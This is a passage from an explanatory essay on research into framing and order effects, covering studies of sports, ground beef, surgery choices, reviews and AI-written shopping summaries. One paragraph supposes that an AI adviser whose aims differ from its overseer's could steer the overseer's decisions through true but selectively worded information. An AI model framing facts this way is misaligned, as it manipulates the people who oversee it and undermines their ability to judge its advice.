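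The d of 0.40 is half the ordinary effect, but the gap in rating points, 1.04 compared with 1.51, is about two thirds of it. The fractions differ because ratings in the paired groups varied more. Neither fraction reliably estimates how much of the ordinary effect comes from inference. With about 130 ratings in each part of the experiment, the difference between the two effects could easily be chance. The second student was also told as fact what would normally be the reader's own vague impression, and people may give a stated fact more weight.

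Inferences are thus enough to produce a framing effect. Leong and colleagues concede that these inferences might come from a pleasant impression of the player, which the word "made" creates first and which then leads students to conclude that other players must be worse. They think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because people draw similar inferences about cups of water and rolls of dice, where neither description is good or bad.

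### Readers who know what is normal

If the wording works by suggesting what is normal, it should have less influence on people who already know what is normal. Leong and colleagues tested this with 364 people online, 198 of whom had answered a notice asking for fans of the NBA, the American professional basketball league. Each person rated a player who had "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws (unopposed shots from a fixed line). Each also rated a medical treatment after which either 85% of patients survive at least five years or 15% die within five years. Participants then took a six-question NBA quiz, with ten seconds per question.

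On the line the researchers fitted to the ratings, the gap between "made" and "missed" was 2.27 points out of 10 for people who got no quiz questions right and 0.56 for those who got all six right. Knowledge of basketball had no such effect on opinions of the treatment, where the gap was 2.46 points at the lowest quiz score and 2.38 at the highest. A knowledgeable fan would realise that 60% is a very poor record, since only six of the 122 players in that season's rankings did worse, but might not know how many patients usually survive a rare disease.

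The result is weaker than it looks from the two predicted gaps. In an unplanned analysis, the pattern held among women but not among men, who showed no framing effect in the basketball story whatever their quiz score. Men also scored higher on the quiz, so the results for the whole group partly mix a difference in knowledge with a difference between the sexes. In the first experiment, knowledge of basketball made no detectable difference, though few of those students claimed to know much about it.

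Leong and colleagues argue that the associative account and query theory cannot easily explain why expertise should matter. Levin and Gaeth's averaging model seems able to. Knowing the usual NBA percentages gives people good evidence about a player, just as tasting beef gives them good evidence about the beef, and in both cases the label has less influence on their opinion. The quiz experiment is therefore stronger evidence that relevant knowledge protects people from framing effects than that leakage is the reason.

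### Whether the effect is an error

Tversky and Kahneman argue that effects like these violate description invariance. Defenders of the leakage account reply that the descriptions convey different information. They think novices who use the hint and experts who ignore it are both behaving reasonably. Flusberg and colleagues extend this argument to framing effects in general, which they call a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

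If that is right, the effect should disappear when people know that the wording carries no hint. Leong's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, tested this prediction with 439 students. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to report the shots a player made or the shots he missed. The other half read that a computer had chosen at random. Both groups rated the player higher when they read "made 40%" than when they read "missed 60%", and whether a recruiter or a computer had chosen the wording made no significant difference. Across the whole sample, the effect converts to a d of about 0.47.

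Two further experiments with ground beef had the same result. Students imagined a friend picking up a package with a torn label and describing the meat as "85% lean" or "15% fat". In one version, the tear had removed the other description, so the friend was reading out the one that was left. The 436 students in this first experiment did not react less to the wording when the friend had so little choice. In another version, the friend used the description that was missing from the label, which should strongly suggest a preference for it. The 381 students in this second experiment did not react more to the wording when the friend made that choice.

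These samples were too small to rule out a modest change in the effect, and some students may have skimmed past the sentence about the computer. But the effect clearly persisted after the justification for it was removed. According to Leong, people may draw such inferences automatically and unknowingly, and so be unable to stop when told that the wording is arbitrary. Sher and McKenzie compare this to a man who knows that a woman's mouth turns up slightly because of a nerve disorder, but who may still feel that she is happy.

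This is a fair defence of the habit, because someone who automatically responds to a hint will usually be right if speakers usually mean something by their choice of words. But students who rate a player by a word that a computer picked at random are still making a mistake, and they have been given what they need to avoid it. In Leong's terms, the response to frames in these three experiments may have been "adaptive", meaning suited to the usual environment, but it was not "adaptable", because it did not change when the environment did.

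The size of people's response to the wording is another difficulty. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, Barnes, Tobin and colleagues (2016) gave people unfamiliar scientific claims and told them either what percentage of later studies had confirmed each claim or what percentage had failed to. In the first experiment, with 172 undergraduates, the share of studies confirming a claim ranged from 9% to 84%. Across the first four experiments, attitudes depended more on whether people read about successes or failures than on the rate.

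Leakage is a reasonable explanation for why the wording has some influence. Few people may know what replication rate is normal, so they would learn little from the number alone and look to the wording for help. Leakage is less convincing as an explanation for why the wording should outweigh the figure, because a speaker's choice between "succeeded" and "failed" is only weak evidence about what is normal, while a rise from 9% to 84% is a large change in how well the claim has held up.

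Replacing percentages with counts, such as "6 of 10 studies", somewhat weakened the effect on attitudes. In a fifth experiment, 662 students made choices instead of reporting attitudes, and counts did not weaken the effect.

Other results suggest that leakage is only part of the explanation. In *Exploring the Role of Pragmatic Reasoning in Linguistic Framing Effects*, Krishnamurthy, Elpers and colleagues (2022) measured how well people infer what a speaker's choice of frame implies. This skill predicted how much identity labels influenced people's attitudes to illegal immigration, but not the other framing effects in the study. The researchers suspect that their test misses some of the relevant skill. That is possible, but the study still doesn't support leakage in those cases. It is also hard to say that the student who would not buy the "25% fat" beef, knowing it was the same, had inferred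 anything about the meat. A simpler explanation is that the student disliked the word. Some people may reasonably care about the words as well as the beef, because they prefer not to think about fat while they eat.

### A speaker with opposed interests

In all these experiments the speaker was neutral or friendly. *Friend or Foe?*, a conference poster by Leong and McKenzie, describes a game in which the speaker sometimes gained by misleading the listener. The full results are in a chapter of Leong's dissertation, which was under review in 2020 and does not appear to have come out in a journal since.

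Seventy-three pairs of students played. In each round, one player, the messenger, saw how full two cups were, a "target" and a "hidden" cup. The messenger sent the other player, the guesser, one of two true messages, saying either how full or how empty the target was. The guesser saw only this message and had to say whether the target was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup. Both players then learned whether the guess was right.

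For the first 16 rounds, both players scored a point for a right guess. For the next 16, the guesser still scored for a right guess but the messenger scored for a wrong one.

| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger chose "full" when the target was the fuller cup | 76% | 58% |
| Messenger chose "full" when the target was the emptier cup | 27% | 60% |
| Guesser answered "fuller" after a "full" message | 76% | 51% |
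| Guesser answered "fuller" after an "empty" message | 33% | 50% |
| Right guesses | 77.6% | 54.3% |

When messengers and guessers had shared interests, messengers chose words that fitted the comparison and guessers relied on them. The target was the fuller cup in half of the rounds, so by Bayes' rule a "full" message raised the probability that it was fuller from 50% to 76 ÷ (76 + 27), or about 74%. When their interests were opposed, the same message left the probability at 58 ÷ (58 + 60), or about 49%. The word no longer carried information, and guessers stopped responding to it.

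Game theory predicts this outcome. A guesser could learn any regular connection between the messenger's words and the cups, and use it to score. If the guesser reacted to the words in any regular way, the messenger could learn that and choose the misleading words. The arrangement is stable only if the messenger's words are unrelated to the cups and the guesser ignores what the messenger says.

The friendly rounds are weaker evidence for a natural speaking habit than they seem. Guessers completed the sentence "The target cup is ___ than the hidden cup" with "fuller" or "emptier", so a pair could do well by matching "full" with "fuller". Leong ran the friendly game again with 49 new pairs and asked about the hidden cup instead. This time, pairs followed the usual convention in 40% of rounds and its exact reverse in another 40%. Averaged over both versions of the question, pairs still followed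 the usual convention more often than the reverse, 53% to 26%. So the habit seems to exist, but players were also inventing a code to suit the question.

People adjusted in this game but not when they read about a computer choosing at random. In the game, they knew exactly what the messenger stood to gain, had just played 16 friendly rounds for comparison, and found out after every guess whether the message had misled them. The experiment cannot show which of these advantages mattered. Leong reports a related game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which one player chose which option the other would get by default. Players accepted the default 90% of the time when interests were aligned and 58% when they were not.

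Leong and McKenzie conclude that framing may be an ineffective tool of policy when the policymaker and the public want different things. That depends on whether the public realises that their aims differ. Suppose that half of all packages of beef are leaner than average, and that a friend calls these "lean" 80% of the time and the rest "lean" 40% of the time. A shopper who hears the friend say "lean" should raise their estimate of the chance that the beef is leaner than average from 50% to 67%. A seller who wants to sell every package calls them all "lean", so the chance stays at 50%. If the shopper interprets the seller's "lean" as they would the friend's, they overestimate the chance by 17 percentage points, and these errors do not cancel out over many purchases because they all favour the seller.

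A speaker who chooses words to suit the facts can mislead a listener more. Suppose the guesser kept answering as in the friendly rounds, but the messenger always sent the word that was true but misleading. When the target was fuller, the messenger would send "empty" and the guesser would be right 33% of the time. When it was emptier, the messenger would send "full" and the guesser would be right 24% of the time. Overall, the guesser would be right in fewer than three rounds in ten, much worse than by tossing a coin.

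### Noticing a hint and rejecting it

People may resist a hint because they distrust the speaker or because they disagree with the hint itself. In the experiment by Holmes and colleagues on girls, boys and mathematics, people who named the key sentence as an influence on their answer were less affected by it. They did as well as everyone else on the separate test of reading such hints, so they had not missed its implication. They also differed from the others only when the sentence implied that boys are better. Holmes and colleagues think that these people recognised a stereotype and rejected it.

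To check this, the researchers gave 395 people the same report about children from Wyoming and Montana, two states with no particular reputation for mathematics. When Montana came second in the comparison, 65% of people said its children were naturally better at mathematics, compared with 43% when it came first. This time, people who named the sentence as an influence followed the hint about as much as those who did not, so noticing the sentence protected people only if they objected to what it implied.

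The evidence for deliberate rejection is indirect, because it rests on people's later explanations and on comparisons between separate experiments. But it suggests a limit to the advice that people should watch for loaded wording. Readers can easily object to a false hint about gender because the stereotype is familiar, but most have no reason to question a false hint that one supplier's failure rate is unusually high, or that a piece of software is unusually reliable, unless they know the usual figures.

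An overseer with all of an AI's information could look those figures up, so the hint about what is normal should be redundant, as it was for the basketball fans who knew that 60% is a poor record. But Leong and colleagues expect experts to remain somewhat sensitive to frames, because a frame can also suggest what the speaker recommends.

A recommendation can help even an overseer who has every fact, since the adviser may have spent longer working out what the facts imply. An overseer who repeats all of the work to check the recommendation saves no time. So a busy overseer has a good reason to heed favourable wording from an adviser who shares the overseer's aims, but the same willingness lets an adviser with other aims steer the decision. Unlike the guessers in the game, the overseer may not know which kind of adviser is speaking, and may never learn whether following the hint was a mistake.

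## Surgery or radiation: patients, doctors and other professionals

A patient may take a hint from a doctor's wording, but wording can sway doctors too. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people die during surgery, but more are alive five years after surgery than after radiation.

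Some respondents read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, reprint the figures:

| Stage | Alive, surgery | Alive, radiation | Dead, surgery | Dead, radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

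Subtracting the percentage of patients who survive from 100 gives the percentage who die, so the facts are the same in both versions. Overall, 75% of those who read about survivors chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths, a difference of 17 percentage points (d of about 0.43).

McNeil and colleagues report that the wording affected all three groups. A teaching page called *Puzzle* gives 84% and 50% for the physicians alone. Those figures may come from only one version of the questionnaire, so they do not show that physicians were easier to sway than patients. But medical training clearly did not prevent the wording from affecting physicians.

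Reading about deaths led people to take more risks in the disease problem, but fewer when choosing between surgery and radiation. McNeil and colleagues thought the immediate danger of surgery stands out more when it is described in deaths, because going from 0 to 10 deaths feels like a larger change than going from 100 to 90 survivors. The flattening value curve of prospect theory would predict this difference.

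Surgery also became more popular when the researchers named the two treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each stage. Neither change is equivalence framing, because people who see the name can draw on what they already believe about surgery, and people who see only an average lifespan can't tell how many patients die during the operation. An adviser could still make either change without telling the patient anything false.

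### Misreading the deaths

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people misunderstand the mortality figures. The 32 people who have died by the end of the first year include the 10 who died during surgery, and the 66 who have died by the end of the fifth year include all 32. A reader who expects each figure to cover only new deaths will add them together and get 108 deaths out of 100 for surgery and 101 for radiation. This mistake is much harder to make with survivors, since anyone alive after five years was also alive after one.

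They first repeated the original problem with 150 students in Milan, a third of them studying medicine and a third statistics. Of those who read about survivors, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read about deaths. The effect appeared in every group and was at least as strong among the statistics students as among the others. Several participants noticed that the deaths seemed to add up to more than 100, and some of them chose radiation because its total was lower.

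In the second experiment, 90 students read the original wording and another 90 read a version that counted each death only once: 10 during surgery, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. With the original wording, 64% chose surgery after reading about survivors and 22% after reading about deaths. With the clearer wording, the figures were 73% and 71%.

In the third experiment, 430 people saw only the mortality version. With the original numbers, 17% chose surgery and 52% thought the figures contained an error. When the death figures did not overlap, 59% to 69% chose surgery, depending on the exact wording, and about 11% suspected an error. Of those who chose radiation with the original numbers, 45% cited its long-term benefit, although radiation is worse in the long term.

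Misreading therefore produced most of the effect in Milan. It probably explains less of the 1982 result, because 58% of McNeil's respondents still chose surgery after reading about deaths, compared with about 20% in Milan. The second experiment was also too small to rule out an effect as large as McNeil's 17 points. With 45 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −16 to +21 points.

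In *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, the philosopher Shang Long Yeo argues that survival and mortality rates may suggest different limits, much as "200 people will be saved" can suggest "at least 200". A doctor who chooses the survival rate to encourage a good decision may then be misleading the patient. In both cases an accurate statement leaves the reader with a false belief, so access to every fact protects an overseer only if the overseer interprets the facts correctly.

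### Doctors and patients in other studies

Doctors did no better than patients when the numbers were simpler. Perneger and Agoritsas (*Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*) surveyed 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients in Geneva by post. They described an invented trial in which 96% of patients survived on a new drug and 94% on an old one. Some people read these survival rates, while others read the same results as death rates or in another format. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (*I.M. Matters*, 2011) reports that the bias was similar in doctors and patients. Knowing what is normal protected basketball fans from framing, but neither doctors nor patients could know the usual results of an invented drug.

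The framing effect can also depend on who the patients are. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, a doctoral dissertation, physicians choosing treatments showed the usual framing effect when the patients had haemophilia but none when the patients were intravenous drug users.

Evidence from real medical decisions is scarce. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer. They found no significant association between the framing of the outcomes and the treatment chosen. This is some evidence that framing matters less in a long consultation about one's own illness than in a questionnaire. But the researchers did not control the wording, and the sample was small. Even a randomised experiment of that size would find a statistically significant effect less than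 half the time if the true shift were 17 points.

*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) found only 16 articles on biases in emergency and intensive care, three of which reported framing effects. One found examples in five of ten interviews with doctors. The other two relied on a qualitative study and a discussion of treatment for very premature babies. These articles don't show how often wording changes what doctors do.

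In an experiment in India, the effect of the wording depended on how far ahead people were looking. Delavande, Lee and Menon (2017), in *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, asked 467 people aged 45 or over to put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely they were to be alive, or to have died, after one, five and ten years. Converted into chances of survival, the average answers for one year were 67% with the survival wording and 64% with the mortality wording, not a clear difference. The averages were 65% and 58% for five years, and 61% and 50% for ten. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, only the ten-year effect remained statistically significant.

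Delavande and colleagues suggest that wording matters more when people are less certain. Participants may also have had trouble using beans to express probabilities. When asked about a board game, only 35% of those who answered gave chances of winning and losing that added up to 100%. Someone who puts six beans on the plate whether asked about survival or death appears to put the chance of survival at 60% under one wording and 40% under the other. The participants were also stating beliefs, not choosing a treatment, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a patient would choose differently.

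### Deciding for someone else

Responsibility for another person might make people more careful. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway. The first three used problems from the participants' own work. Financial advisers considered a pension investment, and leaders in local government and at a hospital considered layoffs. The fourth gave a mixed group of employees and leaders a salary negotiation problem. In each experiment, about half of the participants decided for themselves, and the rest decided for a client or colleague.

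Everyone answered both the gain and loss versions, in random order, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

| Participants | Number | Gain version | Loss version | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 271 | 3.16 | 3.48 | 0.15 |
| Local government leaders | 237 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 0.18 |
| Hospital leaders and staff | 239 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 0.18 |
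| Mixed employees and leaders | 590 | 3.28 | 3.61 | 0.15 |

The effect was statistically significant in every experiment, but it was small. By Mayiwar's measure, the frame accounted for 2% to 4% of the variation that remained after allowing for stable differences between people. The average answer favoured the safe plan under both wordings.

These values of d are much lower than the 0.60 that Many Labs found for the disease problem, but expertise may not be the reason. Participants saw the two versions one after the other and could repeat their first answer. The mixed group, whose problem had nothing to do with their jobs, was also no more susceptible to framing than the specialists. The more striking result is that framing still had an effect when people saw both versions within minutes.

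Deciding for someone else did not reliably change the framing effect, although the experiments were too small to detect a modest reduction. Leaders may have little incentive to resist framing. Mayiwar cites research by Dorison and Heller in which people placed more trust in decision-makers whose choices changed with the frame.

In one experiment, advising someone else seemed to make the framing effect larger. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) reports on 404 first-year medical students in China who were given a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer. Of 100 surgical patients, 50 would survive the operation and 40 would be alive after five years. All 100 radiation patients would survive treatment, but 20 would be alive after five years. Students chose for themselves or advised a patient, and they read about survivors,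 deaths or both. They answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery).

| Task | Survivors only | Both | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Wording had no significant effect on the students' choices for themselves, but it changed their advice by 1.25 points (d of about 0.9). The difference between these two effects is described as significant in the paper's abstract but as not significant in its results section. Calculated from the published averages, the difference is about two and a half standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in a hundred experiments.

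Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to psychological distance. People choosing for themselves may concentrate on the immediate danger of the operation, whatever the wording. Advisers think more about the long-term result, unless a description of deaths reminds them of the immediate danger. This explanation is plausible, but the students had no real patients and little medical knowledge. Mayiwar's study of working professionals provides better evidence about people who carry responsibility, and their responsibility neither increased nor clearly reduced the framing effect.

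### Does a reflective style protect people?

If framing effects come from quick, intuitive judgment, people who like to think things through should be less susceptible. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, tested this with 190 undergraduates and 316 online workers. Participants imagined that a $600 investment had gone bad. In the gain version, they could keep "exactly one-third ($200)" or take a one-in-three chance of keeping everything. The loss version described the same options by what they would lose.

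Participants also completed four tests. One contained puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more. The others measured confidence with numbers, openness to opposing evidence and enjoyment of hard thinking. The framing effect was d = 0.50 in the first sample and d = 0.34 in the second, but none of the tests predicted who would choose in line with the frame, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.08 across both samples.

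The test was not very sensitive because each person saw only one version. Someone unaffected by wording would still have a 50% chance of choosing in line with the frame. If the more reflective half of the participants had been immune and the rest had shown twice the average effect, about 50% of the first group and 70% of the second would have chosen in line with the frame, which gives a correlation of only about 0.2 in size. The results count against protection that strong, but the test could have missed a small amount.

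People who enjoy hard thinking may be better at spotting an inconsistency between two versions of a problem than at resisting the framing of one. Mandel and Kapler recount that LeBoeuf and Shafir found such people as susceptible to framing as everyone else when they saw only one version, but more consistent than others when they saw both. Levin and colleagues showed the two versions a week apart and found no such advantage, perhaps because fewer people remembered the first one.

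Making people deliberate has had mixed results. Asking for reasons did not reduce the framing effect in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, but the effect vanished when Takemura asked people to write a justification. Almashat and colleagues reduced it by having people list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The list may work by making people write down the half of the information that the description left out.

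### Showing both frames

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2014) argues that experts can avoid framing an outcome by describing it both ways. For example, a doctor can say that 90% of patients are alive after five years and 10% are dead. Giving both figures avoids the recommendation that, he argues, a doctor signals by choosing only one. He adds that a doctor who fears a lawsuit may prefer to signal a recommendation rather than state it openly.

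People who are told both how many patients survive and how many die tend to answer like people who are told only how many survive. Among Peng's students who advised a patient, those given both descriptions averaged 3.03, significantly above the 2.16 for deaths alone and fairly close to the 3.41 for survivors alone. Peng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues in which people saw graphs of survival over time, graphs of mortality or both. Those who saw only mortality graphs were less likely than the other two groups to want preventive surgery.

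Peng's students who had both sets of figures may have answered like those given survival figures because survival was easier to compare. They could compare survivors after five years directly, 40 against 20. To compare deaths, they had to add the 50 people who died during surgery to the 10 who died later, then compare 60 with 80. The Milan results fit this explanation, since people who read about deaths in a clearer form chose surgery about as often as those who read about survivors.

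Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, gave people more data, with figures for six points in time. Both patients and physicians preferred the option that survival wording had favoured in earlier studies. So an adviser who must give both frames can still influence the choice by deciding how many time points to include.

None of this shows that the answer people give after seeing both frames is the right one. *I.M. Matters* reports that a description combining survival, mortality and the relative fall in deaths produced the most accurate decisions in the Geneva survey. But Perneger and Agoritsas were looking for the single format that best matched the combined description, so the combined description was their standard of accuracy. That standard is sensible because it gives the reader the most information, but the survey could not test it.

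Pictures and natural frequencies, which are counts such as "10 out of 100 people", do not reliably remove the effect. McNeil's problem already used such counts, and Armstrong's groups differed even though everyone saw graphs. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* (Barnes, Faasse and colleagues, 2019) reviews a trial with 292 heart and lung patients about to have a flu vaccination. Some learned that 60% of people do not get a sore arm, and others that 40% do. Both groups received this information in speech, writing and pictures, with percentages and counts. Three days later, the patients given the positive description reported fewer side effects and had missed less work.

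Four studies in that review used this kind of framing, and in three of them the positive description somewhat reduced the side effects people reported (d of about 0.2 to 0.5). None of them compared the same descriptions with and without pictures, so pictures might still weaken the effect. The vaccine trial shows that wording can change the outcome as well as the decision, because a patient who expects a side effect is more likely to report one. A doctor who gives both figures may therefore have a good reason to put the positive one first.

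Giving both frames to someone who must decide on another person's behalf removes most of the power that whoever supplies the figures has to steer the decision by choosing one frame. Compared with giving both, giving only deaths moved the advice of Peng's students 0.87 points towards radiation, and giving only survivors moved it 0.38 points towards surgery. An overseer who has the figures can get the same protection without relying on the adviser to give both frames, by subtracting each percentage from 100 and writing down the result before deciding.

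Even after reading both descriptions, Peng's students leaned further towards surgery when advising a patient (3.03) than when choosing for themselves (2.56), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Surgery carries a risk of dying now but offers a better chance of being alive in five years, and people value those things differently. An adviser who has read the figures in both forms still has to ask the patient which matters more.

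## Reviews before or after an AI summary: the order of information

An adviser who describes an outcome in both ways still has to put one description first. Online shops such as Amazon make a similar choice when they place an AI-written summary of customers' reviews above the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the summary has more influence when it comes first. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

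They recruited 278 American adults online and asked them to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants first saw its title, picture and description from Amazon. Next they read either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each of these three stages, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the summary first for all four products or the reviews first for all four.

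The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and every participant saw all four combinations. The reviews were real and had high or low star ratings. The researchers made each opposing summary by hand, keeping the structure and reversing the judgments, so that a camera with a "fast" autofocus became one with a "slow" autofocus. The positive and negative summaries therefore contained different claims about a product, so comparing them does not test framing. Only the comparison of orders holds the facts constant, because both groups had read the same words by the end.

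The researchers measured how far each source moved a rating toward its own tone. The table shows the shifts after the AI summary, in points on the five-point scales. These were calculated from the published regression for a person whose previous rating was average.

| AI summary | Attitude, summary before reviews | Attitude, summary after reviews | Purchase intent, summary before reviews | Purchase intent, summary after reviews |
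|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The summary changed attitudes more than twice as much when it came before the reviews as when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, perhaps partly because Amazon's descriptions already make products sound good, which leaves the ratings little room to rise.

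Participants ranked the reviews as much more helpful than the description or the summary, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Yet in about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary even though the summary had moved their rating further. The opposite mismatch occurred in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them. They may be right, but a summary can influence people without helping them. Someone who was misled by a summary and then corrected by the reviews could accurately call the summary unhelpful.

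### Why order should not matter

The order of the evidence does not affect an ideal reasoner's final belief. Suppose a shopper thinks a camera is equally likely to be good or bad, so the odds that it is good are 1. The shopper then reads favourable reviews, which are three times as likely for a good camera as for a bad one, and an unfavourable summary, which is half as likely for a good camera as for a bad one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 and then by ½, giving odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. Reading the summary first means multiplying by ½ and then by 3, which gives the same result.

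A summary and the reviews it is based on overlap, so the second source should count only for what it adds to the first. The final belief is still the same in either order, because the probability of finding both pieces of evidence does not depend on which one the shopper reads first. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) point out that one could reconcile any order effect with Bayes' rule by treating the order itself as evidence, but they object that this gives no guidance on whether the first or the last item should count for more. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, a 2021 paper in economic theory, calls the absence of order effects informational path independence.

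Even for an ideal reasoner, though, the order of reading can change how much a single source shifts a belief. Suppose a summary contained only what the reviews say. Shoppers would learn something from it if they read it first, but not if they had already read the reviews. They would hold the same belief after reading both, whatever the order. The difference between 0.89 and 0.39 therefore does not by itself show that order affects the final judgment.

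Wang and colleagues predicted that final judgments would lean towards whichever source came first, and they report that their results support this. But their test compares the shifts in ratings immediately after each source, not the final ratings. Averaged over summaries and reviews, these shifts were 0.25 points larger in the group that saw the summary first. The difference was about 0.5 points for the summaries and almost zero for the reviews.

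### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known account of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, people start from their current belief and adjust it as each item arrives, and the size of the adjustment depends on where they start. Beliefs run from 0 to 1, and each item has a strength s between −1 and +1. In the version for judging whether a claim is true, the rules are:

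after unfavourable evidence: new belief = old belief + a × old belief × s

after favourable evidence: new belief = old belief + b × (1 − old belief) × s

The weights a and b measure how sensitive a person is to unfavourable and favourable evidence, respectively. The rules contain a contrast effect, meaning that the stronger the current belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

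For example, a person might start at 0.5, have both weights at 1, and receive one item of strength +0.6 and another of −0.6. If the favourable item comes first, it raises the belief by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to 0.8. The unfavourable item then lowers it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.32. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.68. The person ends up believing the claim if the favourable item comes last and doubting it if the unfavourable item does. With both weights at 1, the gap between the two orders always equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), whatever the starting belief.

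The model predicts no such effect when all the evidence points the same way. An item of +0.6 closes 60% of the remaining distance to 1, leaving 40%, and an item of +0.3 leaves 70%. Together they leave 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the original distance, in either order.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, a 1993 test of the model, confirmed its prediction for conflicting evidence. The later item had more influence, and this effect grew as the difference in strength between the two items increased. The effect persisted even when the experimenters trained participants to understand the task.

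Legal decisions show the same pattern. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case, four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. Among those who judged the probability of guilt after every piece, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Order made no significant difference for the others, who gave a judgment only after each complete set. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once, and order again made no significant difference to the final estimates (61% and 55%).

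The people who judged piece by piece seem to have combined the evidence fairly well. Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if they were innocent, and put the answers into Bayes' rule. The results were generally close to the beliefs participants reported. Since Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order, the order seems to have changed how strong people thought each item was. An alibi may sound better to someone who has just read the case against the defendant.

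Legal training did not clearly reduce the effect of order. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and the half that came last had more influence on the final rating of guilt. The effect was not detectably weaker in any group, although with so few prosecutors and attorneys the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants read the material at home, so the researchers could not check that they followed the intended order, but a supervised experiment had the same result.

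The same study also found that when participants had to rate the defendant's guilt after reading the first half, the second half moved their final rating further. Asking a supervisor for a provisional verdict partway through a review may therefore give more influence to whoever decides what the supervisor reads next.

### Applying the model to the shopping experiment

Wang and colleagues asked for ratings after every stage, and the sources disagreed for half of the products. Under these conditions, the belief-adjustment model predicts that the last source will have more influence, but Wang and colleagues report that the first source had more.

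Much of this conflict disappears if one works out where people ended up. Participants who had seen only one source could not yet react to a disagreement, so any effect of disagreement must have come from the second source. Combining this with the published regressions gives a rough reconstruction of the cases in which the summary and the reviews disagreed:

| | AI summary first | Reviews first |
|---|---|---|
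| Shift towards the first source | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Shift towards the second source | 1.73 | 0.47 |
| Net result | 0.84 towards the reviews | 0.59 towards the reviews |

The calculation does not account for differences in people's ratings before they read each source, so the gap of 0.25 between the two orders may not be real. If it is, it favours the source read last. Either way, the summary does not appear to have kept its advantage once people had read reviews that contradicted it.

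The effect of the reviews was close to what the model predicts. Reviews that contradicted the summary moved attitudes about 1.6 times as far when they came second as when they came first, while reviews that agreed with it moved them about 0.4 times as far. In the worked example, the first item moves the belief by 0.30, and the second moves it by 0.48 if it contradicts the first or by 0.12 if it agrees, which gives the same two ratios. The match is this close partly by luck, since 0.6 was an arbitrary choice of strength.

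Under the model, an AI summary that contradicted the reviews should have moved attitudes further when participants read it after the reviews than before them, but it moved them about half as far. Participants may have trusted the reviewers' own accounts more, or felt that a summary added little to reviews they had just read.

The experiment required everyone to go through both the reviews and the AI summary, but shoppers don't have to. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in a search engine are less likely to click on the links below it. A shopper who stops at the summary is left with its full 0.89-point shift.

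### When the first item has the advantage

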